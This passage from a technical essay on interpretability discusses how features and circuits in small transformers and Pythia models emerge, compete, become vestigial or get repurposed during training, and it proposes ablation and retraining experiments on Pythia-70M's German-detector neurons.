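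When the team prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, ICL never appeared, but CIWL developed at nearly the usual pace. So although the second-layer heads normally switched from ICL to CIWL, ICL was not a necessary step towards CIWL. ICL also didn't depend on lucky initial weights. When the team disabled the three first-layer heads that normally supported it from the start of training, ICL was only slightly delayed.

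The strategies compete for the first layer because a head that puts most of its attention on the previous token can't put most of it on the current one. Singh and colleagues captured both the help and the competition in a small model of the loss:

$$L = \big(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\big)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

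Here $a$ stands for the first layer's role in ICL and $d$ for its role in CIWL, and $b$ and $c$ stand for the parts they share. Stars mark target values, and $\otimes$ forms all products of the vectors' entries. The constant $\mu$ makes ICL slightly worse in the long run, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the competition. The team gave $d$ 160 entries and the other vectors 20 each, which makes CIWL slower to learn.

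Replacing the vectors with single numbers, all with a target of 1, shows why ICL fades. With $\mu = \alpha = 0.1$, the loss is 0.1 once ICL is complete ($a = b = c = 1$ and $d = 0$). The slope of the loss with respect to $d$ is −0.2 at that point, so training increases $d$. The competition term then pushes $a$ down until $a = 0$, $d = 1$ and the loss is 0. If $\mu = 0$, the loss is already 0 once ICL is complete, so ICL remains.

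This suggested that ICL would last if it worked as well as CIWL. In the original task, ICL was at a disadvantage because it had to match two different drawings of the same character, while a label always looks the same. When Singh and colleagues made the matching image identical to the query, ICL persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in 12-layer transformers with feed-forward layers, although it hadn't disappeared completely in the comparison runs at that size either.

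These experiments suggest that early features are dropped or reassigned because of competition for limited capacity, and that the reuse of existing parts determines which functions can form early. But they don't support a general rule. In small networks with feed-forward layers and only five images per class, ICL disappeared and then returned. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found temporary ICL in a one-layer transformer that never learned induction heads, so the loss of ICL doesn't always depend on them.

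### What carries over to language models

Some heads in Pythia also stay in use but change function, including induction heads that become function-vector heads. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1B is a closer parallel to the small transformer's circuit, because some neurons in its earlier stage stayed in use while the later heads that carried their signal changed. In the small transformer, the earlier part of the circuit changed instead, and the later part stayed.

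The theory also fits the survival of induction in Pythia and OLMo. Ordinary text often repeats tokens exactly, which resembles the condition with identical images, where ICL lasted. The match is loose because many strategies help predict text at once, and because the small network had trained on each class about 4,700 times by 20 million sequences, far more often than a language model trains on most passages.

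*Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) followed in-context learning through the Pythia checkpoints and found that different aspects of it developed differently. Tracking each ability over training can't show whether two abilities rely on the same part of the model. One could test this by running the later layers of one Pythia checkpoint on the output of another's earlier layers, as Singh et al. did with their model. He et al. exchanged only the readout. Pythia's feature directions rotate between checkpoints, so a failed exchange would be hard to interpret unless the test first corrected for that rotation.

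### Machinery that outlasts its function

An early component could also stay in place after the model stops needing it. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the German-neuron study, suggested on the podcast AXRP in 2023 that models might contain "weird vestigial organs" left over from early training. He knew of no concrete example, but said he would be very surprised if there were none.

Ranadive and colleagues published a possible explanation later that year. They describe the class-selective channels that remain in a trained ResNet-50 as vestigial. Early in training, the early and late parts of the network had very similar representations. They speculate that the late layers could use selective channels directly at that stage, as a crude shortcut to the answer.

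Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop, also uses selective neurons as an example of a vestigial property in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). She says preventing them from forming improves performance. Ranadive and colleagues found that the effect depends on how strongly one suppresses selectivity. A penalty weight of 1 from the start made little difference, while a weight of 5 or more harmed learning.

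The channels are only a partial example. Much of the early selectivity was gone by the end of training. Removing the channels that were still selective did some damage, but less than removing random channels.

Speech models offer a clearer case of structure outlasting its function. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes models that switched abruptly from one language to another, like children adopted abroad. Their behaviour showed no sign of the first language, but they kept internal traces of it and relearned its sound contrasts faster than comparable models without the early exposure. The switch removed the need for the first language, whereas German text kept appearing in Pythia's pretraining, so if a German detector fell out of use there, it would need a different explanation.

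Neither example establishes that a component became vestigial during language-model pretraining. The two heads that first carried number agreement in Pythia-1B would be worth checking. They would fit Nanda's description if they still carry the subject's number at the end of training, but removing them together affects neither agreement nor anything else the model does on varied text.

### A direction that finds a use after pretraining

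A model starts to use some features from pretraining only when a developer trains it further. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) studies backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. It compares the base model Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version fine-tuned to reason at length.

The team had the tuned model write 300 reasoning traces and another language model mark where it backtracked. They then ran the base model on the same text and computed

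$$v = \bar a_{\text{before backtracking}} - \bar a_{\text{overall}},$$

the difference between its average activation shortly before backtracking and its average activation in general. The best positions were about 13 to 8 tokens before the event, and the best layer was around the tenth of 32.

Adding $v$, the base model's direction, to the tuned model's activations made the tuned model write words such as "wait" much more often. Neither $v$ nor the corresponding direction from the tuned model, which had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with $v$, had this effect when added to the base model's activations. Because $v$ didn't directly favour words such as "wait" or "but" at the output, later layers of the tuned model must have responded to it in a way that the base model's layers did not.

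This resembles the German neuron, which also existed before later layers depended on it. But Ward and colleagues haven't identified what the direction represented in the base model or shown that this earlier function faded. The direction may simply have gained a second use, so "repurposing" may be too strong. The direction was also active in many contexts and didn't reliably track backtracking, and random noise somewhat increased the use of "wait" too. Removing the direction from the tuned model would test how much the model's ordinary backtracking depends on it. The study covers only one pair of models.

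### An experiment on the German detectors

Pythia-70M is small enough to test the causes of loss directly. The first step would use public checkpoints of the original model and the nine further runs in PolyPythias, at steps 512 and 1,000 and every 1,000 steps up to 16,000, which covers both readings of the checkpoint numbers. Steps 90,000 and 143,000 would show whether any lost function returned. In each run, the researcher would find every neuron that exceeds an F1 of 0.85 for German and measure:

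- the difference in its activation between German and English, multiplied by the length of its output vector
- the accuracy of a German probe refitted to the residual stream after every layer
- the rise in loss on German text when all the detectors are ablated together
- the texts that activate each former detector most strongly, and the rise in loss on such texts when it is ablated

The controls would be neurons that never detected German, taken from the same layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* notes that accuracy cannot fall far when a model is already near chance, so loss is a better measure here than benchmark accuracy.

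If a shared direction were the cause, the probe would stay accurate as the individual neurons declined, and removing the probe's direction would raise the German loss even when removing the surviving detectors did not. Distinguishing the other causes requires new training runs with the original data order, three seeds for each condition and a checkpoint every 50 steps. Each run could stop at step 16,000, after about 34 billion tokens, or 11% of the original training.

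| Change from the standard run | Result that would support the cause |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers twice as wide | Limited capacity: a larger share of detectors keeps its function |
| No weight decay | Pruning by weight decay: detectors that would have fallen silent stay active |
| Half the peak learning rate | Disturbance by large updates: fewer detectors have declined by the time the model reaches the same loss |
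| German signal removed from the detectors until they would normally decline | A head start: the same neurons acquire their later functions late or not at all |

Comparing the runs at equal loss matters because a lower learning rate slows all learning, including that of whatever might replace the detectors. The last condition needs a control run that removes an unrelated signal of the same size from the same neurons, since any disturbance that large could delay the neurons' later functions.
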